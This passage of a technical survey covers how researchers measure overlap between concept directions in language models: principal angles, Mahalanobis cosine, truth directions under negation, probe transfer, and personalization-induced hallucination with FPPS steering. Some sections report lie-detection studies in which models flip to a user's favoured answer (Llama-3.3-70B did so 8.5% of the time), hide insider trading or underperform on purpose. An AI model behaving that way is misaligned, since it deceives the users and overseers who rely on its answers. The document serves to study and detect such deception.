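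A language model then judged which values the steered answers emphasised more than unsteered answers did. In the 3B model, correcting the weights raised the target value's advantage over the other three from 5.9 to 14.0 percentage points, so at least part of the spillover came from the overlap. But the uncorrected probe directions, which were nearly perpendicular (condition number 1.9), gave an advantage of only 5.8 points, so their effects were no more specific than those of the heavily overlapping directions.

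### Overlap between subspaces

If a concept varies along several directions at once, it occupies a subspace, such as a plane. Principal angles, rather than a single cosine, then describe its overlap with another concept. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later one is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to those already chosen from the same subspace. To compute the angles, a researcher describes each subspace by k mutually perpendicular vectors of length 1 and puts these in the columns of matrices U_A and U_B. The singular values of U_AᵀU_B are the cosines of the principal angles.

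The floor and a wall of a room share a line, so their principal angles are 0 and 90 degrees, with cosines of 1 and 0. Two planes in a higher-dimensional space might have two angles of 45 degrees and share no line. The average squared cosine is 0.5 in both cases, so the separate angles are worth reporting.

Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces*, use this average as their measure of overlap:

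overlap = ‖U_AᵀU_B‖² / k

Here the double bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The overlap is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones. This measure is applied to conceptors, which are filters that mostly keep the directions in which a set of hidden states varies most. A direction with variance r passes through the filter with strength r / (r + λ), where λ is a constant. If λ is 1, a variance of 9 gives a strength of 0.9 and a variance of 0.1 gives about 0.09.

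Conceptors were fitted to 100 pairs of opposing sentences for each of three concepts, and the 20 strongest directions were compared. The overlaps below are averaged over layers.

| Model | Sentiment and depression | Sentiment and political leaning | Depression and political leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.321 | 0.154 | 0.163 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.300 | 0.134 | 0.143 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.332 | 0.169 | 0.182 |
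| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.318 | 0.096 | 0.108 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.221 | 0.035 | 0.042 |

If the overlap is 0.182, deleting one concept's 20 directions leaves an average of 81.8% of the squared length of the other concept's directions. Across the five models, removing the political directions leaves 81.8–96.5%, while removing either the sentiment or the depression directions leaves 66.8–77.9% of the other's. These percentages follow from the geometry alone and do not show how removal would change the model's answers.

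Two random subspaces with k dimensions each have an expected overlap of k/d, which is 20/4,096, or about 0.005, in Llama 3.1 8B. All three overlaps in that model are far higher. But the 20 strongest directions also contain ordinary variation in topic and wording, which any two sets of sentences may share, so the overlap between sets of neutral sentences would be a better baseline. The ranking of the overlaps is more informative than their sizes, because sentiment and depression overlapped most in all 168 combinations of model and layer.

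### The choice of inner product

An ordinary cosine gives every number in a hidden state equal weight, but training does not guarantee that this is the right geometry, as *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) points out. In a simplified model, the score for each token is the dot product of a hidden state and that token's vector. Tripling the first number in every hidden state and dividing the first number in every token vector by three leaves the scores unchanged but changes angles between directions. For example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but they become (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8.

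This ambiguity affects cosines but not readouts. A probe for the stretched hidden states would divide its first weight by three, so its dot product with any shift in the hidden state would be unchanged. A personalization shift that lowers a factual readout by 2.4 would therefore still lower it by 2.4 after the stretching, but its cosine of −0.4 with the factual direction could change.

Kiho Park and colleagues proposed a solution in 2024, the causal inner product. They call two concepts causally separable if one can change without affecting the other, as a word's language can change without changing its gender. They wanted a geometry in which such concepts are perpendicular. Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, restate the formula as

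⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ v

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the token vectors, a table of how much they vary along each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. Dividing by the covariance undoes stretches. If the variances in the example are 9 and 1, the product of (3, 1) and (3, −1) is 9/9 − 1/1 = 0, and the right angle returns. For differences between hidden states, *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) multiplies by the covariance of the token vectors instead, since the two kinds of vector stretch in opposite ways.

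A right angle under this inner product is weak evidence that concepts are separable. Lee and colleagues report the objection that dividing by the covariance can make even random vectors nearly perpendicular. They also note that the theory covers only the last layer, whereas many studies read truth from middle layers. Marinov and colleagues acknowledge the first problem in their study of 28 language pairs in three models. Directions for language pairs with no language in common were mostly nearly perpendicular, so they looked at the exceptions, which followed known relationships between languages. That pattern is harder to attribute to the size of the space.

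### Mahalanobis cosine similarity

Mahalanobis cosine similarity is a way to compare probes. It uses the covariance Σ of the hidden states in a particular dataset:

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv)

Suppose the hidden states have a variance of 100 along the first dimension and 1 along the second, and the two dimensions are uncorrelated. The probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) then have a Mahalanobis cosine of (100 − 9) / (100 + 9), or about 0.83. Their outputs are therefore strongly positively correlated, even though their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9) / 10 = −0.8.

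Four hidden states with this covariance show why.

| Hidden state | Score from (1, 3) | Score from (1, −3) |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) | 13 | 7 |
| (10, −1) | 7 | 13 |
| (−10, 1) | −7 | −13 |
| (−10, −1) | −13 | −7 |

Both probes give positive scores to the same two states and negative scores to the other two. The correlation between the columns is 0.83. This is also the probes' Mahalanobis cosine, which is the correlation between two probes' scores on the dataset. The ordinary cosine is misleading here because most of each probe's length lies along a dimension in which the data hardly vary.

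The Mahalanobis cosine depends on the dataset, so the same two probes can have a high value on one set of statements and a low one on another. It also gives most weight to dimensions with high variance. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) reports that concept directions in 17 models lay less along those dimensions than comparable random directions did. The cosine can therefore depend heavily on a small part of each concept direction. This weighting is appropriate for predicting a probe's scores, which high-variance dimensions affect strongly, but less so for studying how the model organises its concepts.

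### Why it tracks a probe's performance on new data

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes on one truth dataset and tested them on another in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026). A probe's AUROC on the second dataset rose almost linearly with its Mahalanobis cosine to a reference probe trained on the second dataset. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte derived the reason for this relationship in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (June 2026).

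Let the new dataset have equally many true and false statements. The vector δ is the difference between the class averages, and Σ_w is the average covariance within the classes. The old probe w has a signal-to-noise ratio of

s = w · δ / √(wᵀΣ_w w)

which is the gap between the average scores of the classes, in units of the spread within them. If the scores in each class follow a normal distribution, the score of a random true statement minus that of a random false one averages s and has a variance of 2 in these units. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

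AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x.

The reference probe is w* = Σ_w⁻¹δ, which achieves the highest possible signal-to-noise ratio, z. The total covariance combines the spread within the classes and the gap between them, Σ = Σ_w + δδᵀ/4. With w scaled so that wᵀΣ_w w = 1, the three products in the cosine are:

- wᵀΣw* = s(1 + z²/4)
- wᵀΣw = 1 + s²/4
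- w*ᵀΣw* = z²(1 + z²/4)

Dividing the first by the square root of the product of the other two gives

cos_Σ(w, w*) = (s/z) √((1 + z²/4) / (1 + s²/4))

which tends to s/√(4 + s²) as z grows. AUROC and the Mahalanobis cosine are then both S-shaped functions of s, and they flatten at similar rates. Plotted against each other they form nearly a straight line, with a slope of 1/√π, or about 0.564, at the centre.

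| Signal-to-noise ratio s | Mahalanobis cosine | AUROC | 0.5 + 0.564 × cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.447 | 0.760 | 0.752 |
| 2 | 0.707 | 0.921 | 0.899 |

If z is large, the reference probe separates the classes almost perfectly, so its scores are practically the same as the labels. The Mahalanobis cosine is then the correlation between the old probe's scores and the labels, and s/√(4 + s²) is the standard formula for that correlation. The result is unsurprising because a probe whose scores correlate with the labels also ranks the statements well.

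The fit to real models is close. The February paper reported that a straight line accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.98) for Llama-3.3-70B at layer 33, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The June paper extended the comparison to gender classification, general language tasks and smaller models.

| Model and datasets | R², Mahalanobis cosine | R², ordinary cosine |
|---|---|---|
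| Llama-3.3-70B, truth | 0.980 | 0.441 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, gender | 0.976 | 0.723 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general tasks | 0.936 | 0.057 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, truth | 0.935 | 0.530 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, truth | 0.994 | 0.656 |

At three other layers of the 70B model, the Mahalanobis cosine gave R² values between 0.963 and 0.990. The ordinary cosine gave less stable results, since the two papers report 0.56 and 0.441 for the same model and layer. It probably does poorly because the data vary along few dimensions. Ying and colleagues estimated fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. The other dimensions add noise to the cosine but hardly affect the scores.

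How the dimensions vary together also matters. When the June paper used only each dimension's variance, R² on the general tasks fell from 0.936 to 0.002.

### When the relationship breaks down

Ying and colleagues identify four changes that make the relationship between the cosine and AUROC less linear. One is to use the within-class covariance instead of the total covariance. The cosine then equals s/z, which does not level off the way AUROC does, and R² on the truth datasets falls from 0.98 to 0.83.

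Using a difference of means as the reference direction lowers R² to 0.79. The derivation assumes the reference direction is the one that best separates the classes. Logistic regression comes close to that direction, but a difference of means ignores the spread within the classes. Difference-of-means directions are common in research on overlapping concepts. Their Mahalanobis cosines are still correlations between scores, but they predict AUROC less well.

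The line also fails when even the best probe separates the classes poorly. In simulations with z between 0.1 and 2, each dataset followed its own line, and a single line fitted to all of them had an R² of 0.666. In the experiments on language models, z was always above 20, partly because some datasets were small. When a hidden state has more dimensions than there are examples, some direction can usually separate the training examples perfectly.

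Correctness directions may well fall into this range. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.804 on trivia questions, which corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of about 1.2. If no linear probe could do better, the best probe would have a Mahalanobis cosine of 1 with itself and an AUROC of 0.804, whereas the straight line predicts nearly perfect performance at that cosine.

Unequal class sizes also change the slope. If a fraction π of the statements is true, the factor 1/4 in the formulas becomes π(1 − π), which is about 25 times smaller when π is 1%. Simulations with fractions from 50% down to 0.4% gave a combined R² of 0.84. Hallucinations can be rare in practice, so a detector would often face this imbalance.

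The line has limited practical use even where it holds. Training the reference probe requires labelled examples from the new dataset, and anyone who has those can measure the old probe's AUROC there directly. Ying and colleagues suggest finding the reference direction without labels, but they leave this to future work. For now, the Mahalanobis cosine is mainly useful for explaining why a probe transfers from one dataset to another.

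The Mahalanobis cosine also describes a whole dataset rather than a single answer. A probe with s = 2 has a Mahalanobis cosine of 0.71 and an AUROC of 0.92. If both classes have the same spread and the threshold lies halfway between their averages, the probe still mislabels about 16% of the statements, and the cosine contains no information about which ones.

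## Is there a single factual direction to measure against?

No single factual direction works for every kind of statement. Language models seem to have many directions that separate true statements from false ones, some specific to one subject and others shared by several. A cosine with "the" factual direction therefore depends on which statements the researcher used to find that direction. It also depends on grammar and context. The word "not" can reverse a probe's classifications, and a conversation can move false answers to the side of the direction where true ones used to be.

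### Early evidence for a shared direction

Marks and Tegmark first located the hidden states that affect whether a model labels a statement true or false. They gave LLaMA-2-13B the statement that Chicago is in Canada to label, then replaced the model's hidden states, one at a time, with those from the same prompt about Toronto. "TRUE" became more likely when the replaced state was at the city's name, the end of the statement, or the end of the prompt. The states at the end of the statement seemed to summarise it, so the probes took those states as input.

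The probes transferred surprisingly well to other datasets. Those trained on number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", labelled Spanish translations with more than 95% accuracy in the 13B and 70B models, although the two datasets share neither topic nor sentence pattern.

A probe might detect how probable a text is rather than whether it is true. For statements about cities, truth correlated at 0.85 with the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text. When the statements included "not", the correlation was −0.63, because "France" is the model's most probable country even after "The city of Paris is not in". Probes trained on probable and improbable text did worse than chance on negated statements like these, so truth probes must detect something besides probability.

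The steering results are harder to interpret. In the 13B model, the difference-of-means direction from city statements scored 0.77, where 1 is a full effect. The direction from merely probable text scored almost as high, at 0.70, and Marks and Tegmark had no explanation for this. Evidently, a direction can change which statements a model labels true without detecting truth well.

### Negation

In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements about cities separated along one direction, and true and false negations of those statements separated along a nearly perpendicular one. Marks and Tegmark suggested that these directions mixed two features, truth and close association. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated, and this association correlates with truth in statements like "Beijing is in China" and with falsehood in negations like "Beijing is not in China".

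Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this idea into a formula for the hidden state at the end of a statement:

h ≈ μ + τG + τpP

Here μ is the average hidden state for the topic, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. G is a general truth direction. P is a polarity-sensitive direction, which points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

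The difference between true and false statements is thus 2(G + P) for affirmative statements and 2(G − P) for negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns roughly the direction G + P. On negated statements, it separates the classes in proportion to (G + P) · (G − P) = |G|² − |P|², so its classifications are reversed whenever P is longer than G.

In LLaMA3-8B, G separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, whether the statements were affirmative or negated. The AUROC for P was close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones. Adding German translations and statements containing "and" or "or" did not reveal a third direction of similar importance. The same plane appeared in models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families. A classifier based on G, with a correction for polarity, correctly classified 94% of 104 clear lies and truthful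 replies in role-play scenarios, compared with 79% for logistic regression. But Bürger and colleagues showed only that truth has at least two dimensions, and other kinds of statement may add more.

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, found an angle of about 115 degrees (cosine −0.415) between the affirmative and negated truth directions in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. The affirmative direction had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements but only 0.079 on negated ones, where it usually scored false statements above true ones. The general direction, halfway between the two, had an AUROC of 0.954 on the negated statements.

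An angle this large matters for any measurement of overlap. If the two truth directions are equally long, P is about 1.6 times as long as G. A personalization shift in the same plane could then be at a right angle to the affirmative direction, so a researcher who had used only affirmative statements would report no overlap, even though the shift has a cosine of 0.84 with the general direction, G.

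Mixing affirmative and negated statements does not always solve the problem. Vicidomini combined pairs of both kinds and took the leading direction of the differences, which had a cosine of 0.959 with the polarity-sensitive direction and only 0.157 with the general one. Which direction dominates also depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that the polarity-sensitive direction dominates in early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the general direction in middle ones. The two are about equal at layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied in LLaMA3-8B.

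### Unfamiliar facts, mixed facts and a full stop

Even among affirmative statements, one direction may not serve equally well everywhere. Vicidomini wrote pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", took the leading direction of the differences between their hidden states, and compared it with a logistic-regression probe. Both were tested on pairs left out of the fitting, with these AUROCs in Qwen2.5-1.5B:

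| Statements | Leading direction | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts | 0.938 | 0.989 |
| 250 pairs from the CounterFact dataset | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact and TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.841 |

CounterFact contains many obscure facts, and the model correctly completed only 64 of 200 prompts from it. Both methods did much worse on it than on common facts, but the gap between them grew only from 0.051 to 0.062, compared with 0.203 on the mixed set.

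Vicidomini concludes that truth takes up more dimensions when the model has not learned the facts or when the facts are of different kinds. The evidence for the first effect is weak. Among 14 models, the gap tended to shrink within the Qwen and Llama families as models completed more prompts correctly, but between the two Granite models it rose from 0.144 to 0.150 as the share of correct completions rose from 26% to 34%.

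The mixed set is better evidence that directions vary with the material, but the gap between the linear probe and the leading direction does not show how many dimensions are involved, because the probe also projects each hidden state onto a single direction. The probe performs better because logistic regression can find a compromise direction that suits all the material, while the leading direction captures whatever differs most within the pairs.

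Small changes in format can matter as much as changes of subject. In Vicidomini's study, directions fitted with and without a full stop at the end of each sentence had a cosine of 0.474, an angle of about 62 degrees. Without the full stop, the last token is the word that makes the statement true or false, so the difference between the directions also reflects the identity of that word. Poulis and colleagues found that asking the model to judge a statement's correctness also changes the direction. According to *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), probes with an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original statements got steadily worse as superficial rewording made the statements less like those used in training, even for facts the model got right when asked.

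### Many truths, or one that narrow training misses?

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, argue that each task has its own direction. They had Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct answer questions from seven datasets, covering trivia, reading, biology and arithmetic. For each dataset, they trained a probe to tell right answers from wrong ones using the hidden state at the end of each answer. Probes transferred well between similar sets of trivia questions but poorly between most other pairs, and most cosines between the probes' directions were below 0.5. *Correctness Is a Direction* likewise reports cosines of at most 0.31 between the correctness directions for science reasoning, biology and TruthfulQA in five models.

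"Orthogonal" is too strong for these results. Random directions in the 3,584 dimensions of Qwen 2.5 7B have a typical cosine of about 0.017, so a cosine of 0.3 would be considerable overlap. The results also use ordinary cosines, which predict transfer less well than Mahalanobis cosines.

Ying and colleagues argue that a probe's poor transfer to other datasets doesn't rule out a general truth direction. A probe learns whatever best separates its training examples, which may be a blend of a general truth direction and features specific to that dataset, so it can miss the general direction even if one exists. They propose instead that general, partly shared and domain-specific truth directions coexist, which they call the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis. They tested it on five types of truth and two types of lying.

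| Type | Example or set-up |
|---|---|
| Definitional truth | "A triangle has three sides" |
| Empirical truth | "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" |
| Logical truth | "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C" |
| Fictional truth | "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" |
| Ethical truth | A verdict on whether a described action is wrong |
| Sycophantic lying | The model drops its own answer for the user's |
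| Expectation-inverted lying | The model is told to play a dishonest person but makes a true statement |

For sycophantic lying, they asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, then repeated the questions with the biography of an invented expert who favoured one answer. The model switched to the expert's answer 8.5% of the time. Each of these cases had a control with the same question and biography, but with the expert favouring the model's original answer. The model agreed with the user in both cases, so a probe could not tell them apart just by detecting agreement.

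The expectation-inverted set separates literal truth from what the user asked for. A true statement counts as the lie in this set, so a perfect detector of literal truth would have an AUROC of 0.

All these probes read the average hidden state over the tokens of a finished answer, so the results don't cover prediction before decoding. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own type of data. Probes trained on one of the five types of truth also worked well on the others, with an AUROC of 0.99 from definitional to empirical truth, for example, but these probes scored only about 0.55 on both types of lying. Transfer from lying to truth was also poor, with an AUROC of 0.60 from sycophantic lying to definitional truth.

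Two features of the design favour transfer between types of truth. Ying and colleagues chose the layer and probe settings that maximised transfer. Also, in every set except the ethical one, a language model produced the false statements by rewriting true ones, sometimes by adding "not", so a probe could gain some accuracy by detecting negation. But many of the probes also worked on separate tests in which models concealed insider trading, underperformed on purpose or lied while playing a role, and detecting negation would not explain that.

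### What joint training can show

A probe trained on all ten domains, including those three tests, did about as well on each as the best single-domain probe. Ying and colleagues take this to confirm that a general direction exists and that training on one domain fails to find it.

Joint training could also succeed without a shared direction. Suppose each of the ten domains has its own truth direction, perpendicular to the other nine. In each domain, true and false statements are 10 units apart along that domain's direction, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The average of the ten directions, scaled to length 1, has a cosine of 1/√10 with each of them. Along this average, true and false statements are 10/√10, or 3.16, units apart in every domain, which gives an AUROC of Φ(3.16/√2), or 0.987. In an eleventh domain whose truth direction is perpendicular to the other ten, the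 same probe would perform at chance.

Testing on a domain left out of training distinguishes between these explanations. When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six tasks and tested it on the seventh, its performance dropped substantially, as did that of the best weighted combination of the six separate probes. A probe trained on all seven tasks performed about as well as the sum of the seven separate probes, which is consistent with the joint probe being mostly a sum. However, Ying and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes trained on more than 40 datasets did transfer to new tasks.

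The transfer among the five types of truth cannot come from such a sum, because each of those probes was trained on only one type. There is good evidence that plain statements share a direction, which a probe can find even with narrow training. It is much less certain that sycophantic lying shares this direction, because the only probe that worked on both was trained on examples of both.

### What erasure decides

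If a model had only one truth direction, deleting it from the hidden states would make every kind of truth undetectable. If each kind of truth had only its own directions, deleting those for one kind would not affect transfer among the others.

Ying and colleagues tested this with LEACE, a method that removes everything a linear probe could use to detect a chosen concept while changing hidden states as little as possible. They erased one type of truth at a time and trained new probes on what remained. The AUROC for the erased type fell to about 0.5, or chance, but the other types remained almost perfectly detectable, so the model cannot have only one truth direction. However, transferring probes between the remaining types failed completely for some pairs and still worked for others, so the types do not have entirely separate directions either.

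The results are consistent with different groups of domains sharing different directions. Ying and colleagues estimated this structure by looking for the smallest set of shared and private subspaces that would reproduce the transfer scores before and after erasure. The fit gave most weight to directions shared by three to six domains. It depends on a built-in preference for few subspaces, so it is a compact description of the scores rather than separate evidence.

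A second procedure looked for directions that work across all domains and directions that work in only one. The researchers trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the hidden states, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this to get five perpendicular general directions. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading. After also removing directions shared by groups of domains, the researchers trained a separate probe on each domain. Most of these probes still worked well in their own domain but performed close to chance in the others.

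These leftover directions may reflect a local kind of truth or just habits of wording in one dataset. Similarly, after Bürger and colleagues removed their two-dimensional plane, true and false statements about cities were still separable, but the new direction that separated them did not carry over to other topics.

Erasure therefore rules out both a single truth direction and a fully separate direction for each type. It does not establish a direction that covers everything, because the five general directions came from training on every domain and could again be sums of domain-specific directions. Anyone reporting an angle to a factual direction should state what kind of statement was used to find that direction, and that kind should match the questions under study.

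### Before and after chat training

Companies turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model by training it further on instructions and human preferences. The poor transfer to sycophantic lying seems to arise partly from this training. Probes trained on four types of truth, all but the ethical one, detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 70B and 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The direction for sycophantic lying was also more similar to those for the other types in the base models.

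Ying and colleagues suggest that this change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but they did not test this explanation by intervening in a model. In the two Qwen models they examined, the difference appeared only when they penalised large probe weights more heavily. In any case, a factual direction taken from a base model may be a poor reference for its chat version.

### Which directions change the answers?

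A direction that detects truth well may do little when added to a model's hidden states. Ying and colleagues steered Llama 8B this way on 1,024 factual questions and compared the probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. On average, directions specific to one domain raised the ratio of correct to wrong by about 5% (0.05 in log units), and the general direction lowered it by about 7% (0.07 in log units).

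The general direction raised the probability of the wrong answer more than that of the right one. Ying and colleagues attribute this to the sycophancy data used to derive it, since the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. Domain-specific directions steered better, but their effects were small, and weakest where the model had initially favoured the wrong answer. Marks and Tegmark found much larger effects, but on an easier task, in which the model labelled a statement already in the prompt.

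Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, searched for steering directions instead of extracting them from labelled statements. They asked models whether simple statements were true and looked for up to five perpendicular directions. Adding each direction had to turn "No" into "Yes" for false statements, removing it had to turn "Yes" into "No" for true ones, and unrelated answers had to stay almost the same. All mixtures of these directions with non-negative weights form a cone. The table gives the average percentage of answers that switched when the researchers tested random mixtures.

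| Model | 1 direction | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

The larger models clearly have several perpendicular directions that control these answers, but these may not all represent truth. A direction that simply made the model say "Yes" would meet the first two conditions, and the datasets contained no negated statements that could distinguish it from a truth direction.

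In Gemma 2 9B, one direction in each cone had a cosine of 0.12 to 0.23 with the difference of means, while the others had cosines of around 0.000000001. These tiny values probably come from the search procedure, since even random directions would have cosines millions of times larger. Yu and colleagues instead interpret them as evidence of additional structure.

### When a conversation reverses the readout

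All the comparisons so far rely on the true side of a direction staying the same. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in Gemma 3 27B. They followed each yes-or-no question with both possible answers, read the hidden state at the answer token, and trained a probe to recognise the factual answer. The margin is the probe's score for the factual answer minus its score for the other one, summed over the questions. A negative margin means the readout is reversed.

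A few lines announcing "opposite day" made the margin negative for basic science questions. The probe might have learned which answer the model was expected to give, which is normally the factual one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data and got a probe that worked in both normal and opposite-day settings.

They then replayed two conversations that other models had supposedly had, one about the model's own consciousness and one in which a model praised the power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The margin stayed roughly the same for general science questions but became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. The accuracy of the tested model's answers also fell, from 77.8% to 0% on chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on general questions. The chakra result is easier to interpret because the factual answers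 to some questions about machine consciousness are open to dispute.

In these experiments, the probe's direction stayed fixed while the answers changed position along it, so the cosine between that direction and another would have been the same before and after. The reversal is also evidence against the idea that somewhat broader training will find a general truth direction, because a probe trained on one context that inverts answers still failed in the next.

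Lampinen and colleagues think the model's representations follow the role it is playing rather than a lasting change in its knowledge. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the margin swung back and forth as each took its turn. Science-fiction stories that the model had supposedly written on request had much less effect. The reversals were somewhat weaker in the 12B version of Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4B. But the team studied few conversations and read the hidden states after the answer, so the results do not show that the reversed representation caused the model's false answers.

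The steering experiments used a different direction, read just before the answer, that predicted whether the model would say "Yes". For the chakra questions, adding this direction made "Yes" more likely in an empty prompt but less likely after the chakra conversation. For the consciousness questions, adding it had a similar effect before and after the conversation.

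## Does a user's history push a model away from the facts?

Adding a user's past chats to a prompt can make a model wrongly answer factual questions it would otherwise get right. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, attribute such errors to an overlap between personalization and factual knowledge in the hidden states. In their experiments, undoing the effect of the history restores many right answers. But they don't measure the angle between that effect and a factual direction, so the overlap remains a hypothesis.

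### From chat history to wrong answer

Many chat assistants store what a user has told them and add it to later prompts. Sun and colleagues use the term personalization-induced hallucination for an answer that follows the user's history instead of the facts. For example, a user who often discusses one film director might ask whether that director or another was born first, and the model might wrongly name the user's favourite. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) covers a different failure, in which models make up facts about the user.

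For a question x and a user history u, the personalization shift is

v_u = h(x, u) − h(x)

where h(x, u) is the hidden state with the history in the prompt and h(x) is the one without it. Sun and colleagues describe the shift as entangled with factual representations. In the geometric sense given in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), two directions are entangled if they are not at right angles. Under this definition, the claim would be that v_u has a sizeable component along a factual direction, pointing towards "false" when the model goes wrong.

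### A benchmark of tempting questions

To study these errors, Sun and colleagues built PFQABench from user histories and factual questions. The histories come from LongMemEval, a collection of simulated chats between users and assistants, and are about 115,000 tokens each. The questions come from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, and answering them requires combining several facts.

The benchmark pairs each of 500 users with a factual question that resembles the user's chats but can't be answered from them. To find these questions, the researchers used a search engine to retrieve the ten factual questions most similar to each chat session. They ranked each user's candidates by how often they appeared across sessions and by their highest similarity to any one session, then sampled one from the top 100. The benchmark also includes 500 personal questions from LongMemEval, which a model can answer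 only from the user's history. The researchers used half of each set for training and half for testing.

Because the selection favours confusing questions, the error rates do not show how often history misleads a model in ordinary use.

A second language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, judged whether each reply contained the correct answer. The share of correct replies is the factual score on one set and the personalized score on the other. A reply such as "Your chats do not mention this" counts as an error on a factual question, and the judge does not check whether a wrong answer came from the history. Refusals and ordinary mistakes therefore lower the factual score just as hallucinations do.

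### Choosing a layer, a probe and a correction

The proposed remedy is Factuality-Preserving Personalized Steering (FPPS), which changes hidden states at one layer while the model generates text. To choose the layer, Sun and colleagues compared the perplexity of the correct answer with and without the history at each layer. Perplexity is high when a model assigns a text low probability. The history raised the correct answer's perplexity in the middle and late layers on factual questions that the model got wrong because of the history, and lowered it in the late layers on personal questions that needed the history. The difference was greatest at layer 25 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and layer 43 of 48 in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

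They then trained a logistic-regression probe at that layer to tell those two groups of questions apart. Its output, p, is meant to estimate the risk that the history is doing harm. In outline, the three variants of FPPS use it as follows:

- Hard steering (FPPS-H) replaces h(x, u) with h(x, u) − v_u = h(x) if p exceeds a threshold τ, and otherwise leaves it alone.
- Soft steering (FPPS-S) replaces h(x, u) with h(x, u) + γs, where s is a factual steering direction and γ sets the strength.
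- Mixed steering (FPPS-M) restores h(x) if p exceeds τ, and otherwise applies the soft correction.

The team tested these on four ways of adding a user's history to a prompt. RAG retrieves relevant past chats. PAG adds a summary of the user, LLM-TRSR builds such a summary by updating it block by block, and DPL describes how the user differs from typical users. The table gives the personalized score, then the factual score, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in per cent.

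| Method | No steering | Hard | Soft | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAG | 47.2 / 17.2 | 37.6 / 80.8 | 48.4 / 20.8 | 46.4 / 75.2 |
| DPL | 37.2 / 12.0 | 28.3 / 75.1 | 36.4 / 17.6 | 36.8 / 78.4 |
| RAG | 35.6 / 8.8 | 25.6 / 80.8 | 36.0 / 31.2 | 34.8 / 80.4 |
| LLM-TRSR | 28.4 / 17.6 | 18.4 / 80.8 | 27.6 / 22.4 | 24.8 / 80.4 |

With PAG, mixed steering raised the factual score from 17.2% to 75.2% and lowered the personalized score only from 47.2% to 46.4%. Hard steering reached slightly higher factual scores in most cases but lowered the score on personal questions by about ten points. The model was evidently able to answer about four in five of the factual questions, but the user's history kept it from doing so.

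Nearly all of the improvement depends on restoring h(x). Soft steering, the variant that most resembles a correction along a factual direction, raised the factual score by at most 5.6 points in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and method. The exception was Llama with RAG, where the gain was 22.4 points.

The probe's output is not a calibrated probability either. The best threshold for mixed steering ranged from 0.07 to 0.69, depending on the model and the method, and the best steering strength ranged from 0.1 to 3.0.

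### Random vectors, longer histories and simulated pupils

Sun and colleagues tested which parts of FPPS mattered by replacing either the probe or the steering vector with a random one. For Llama with RAG, the average of the personalized and factual scores was 22.2% without steering and 57.6% with the full method. It was 52.4% with the trained probe and a random vector, but 31.0% with a random probe and the learned vector.

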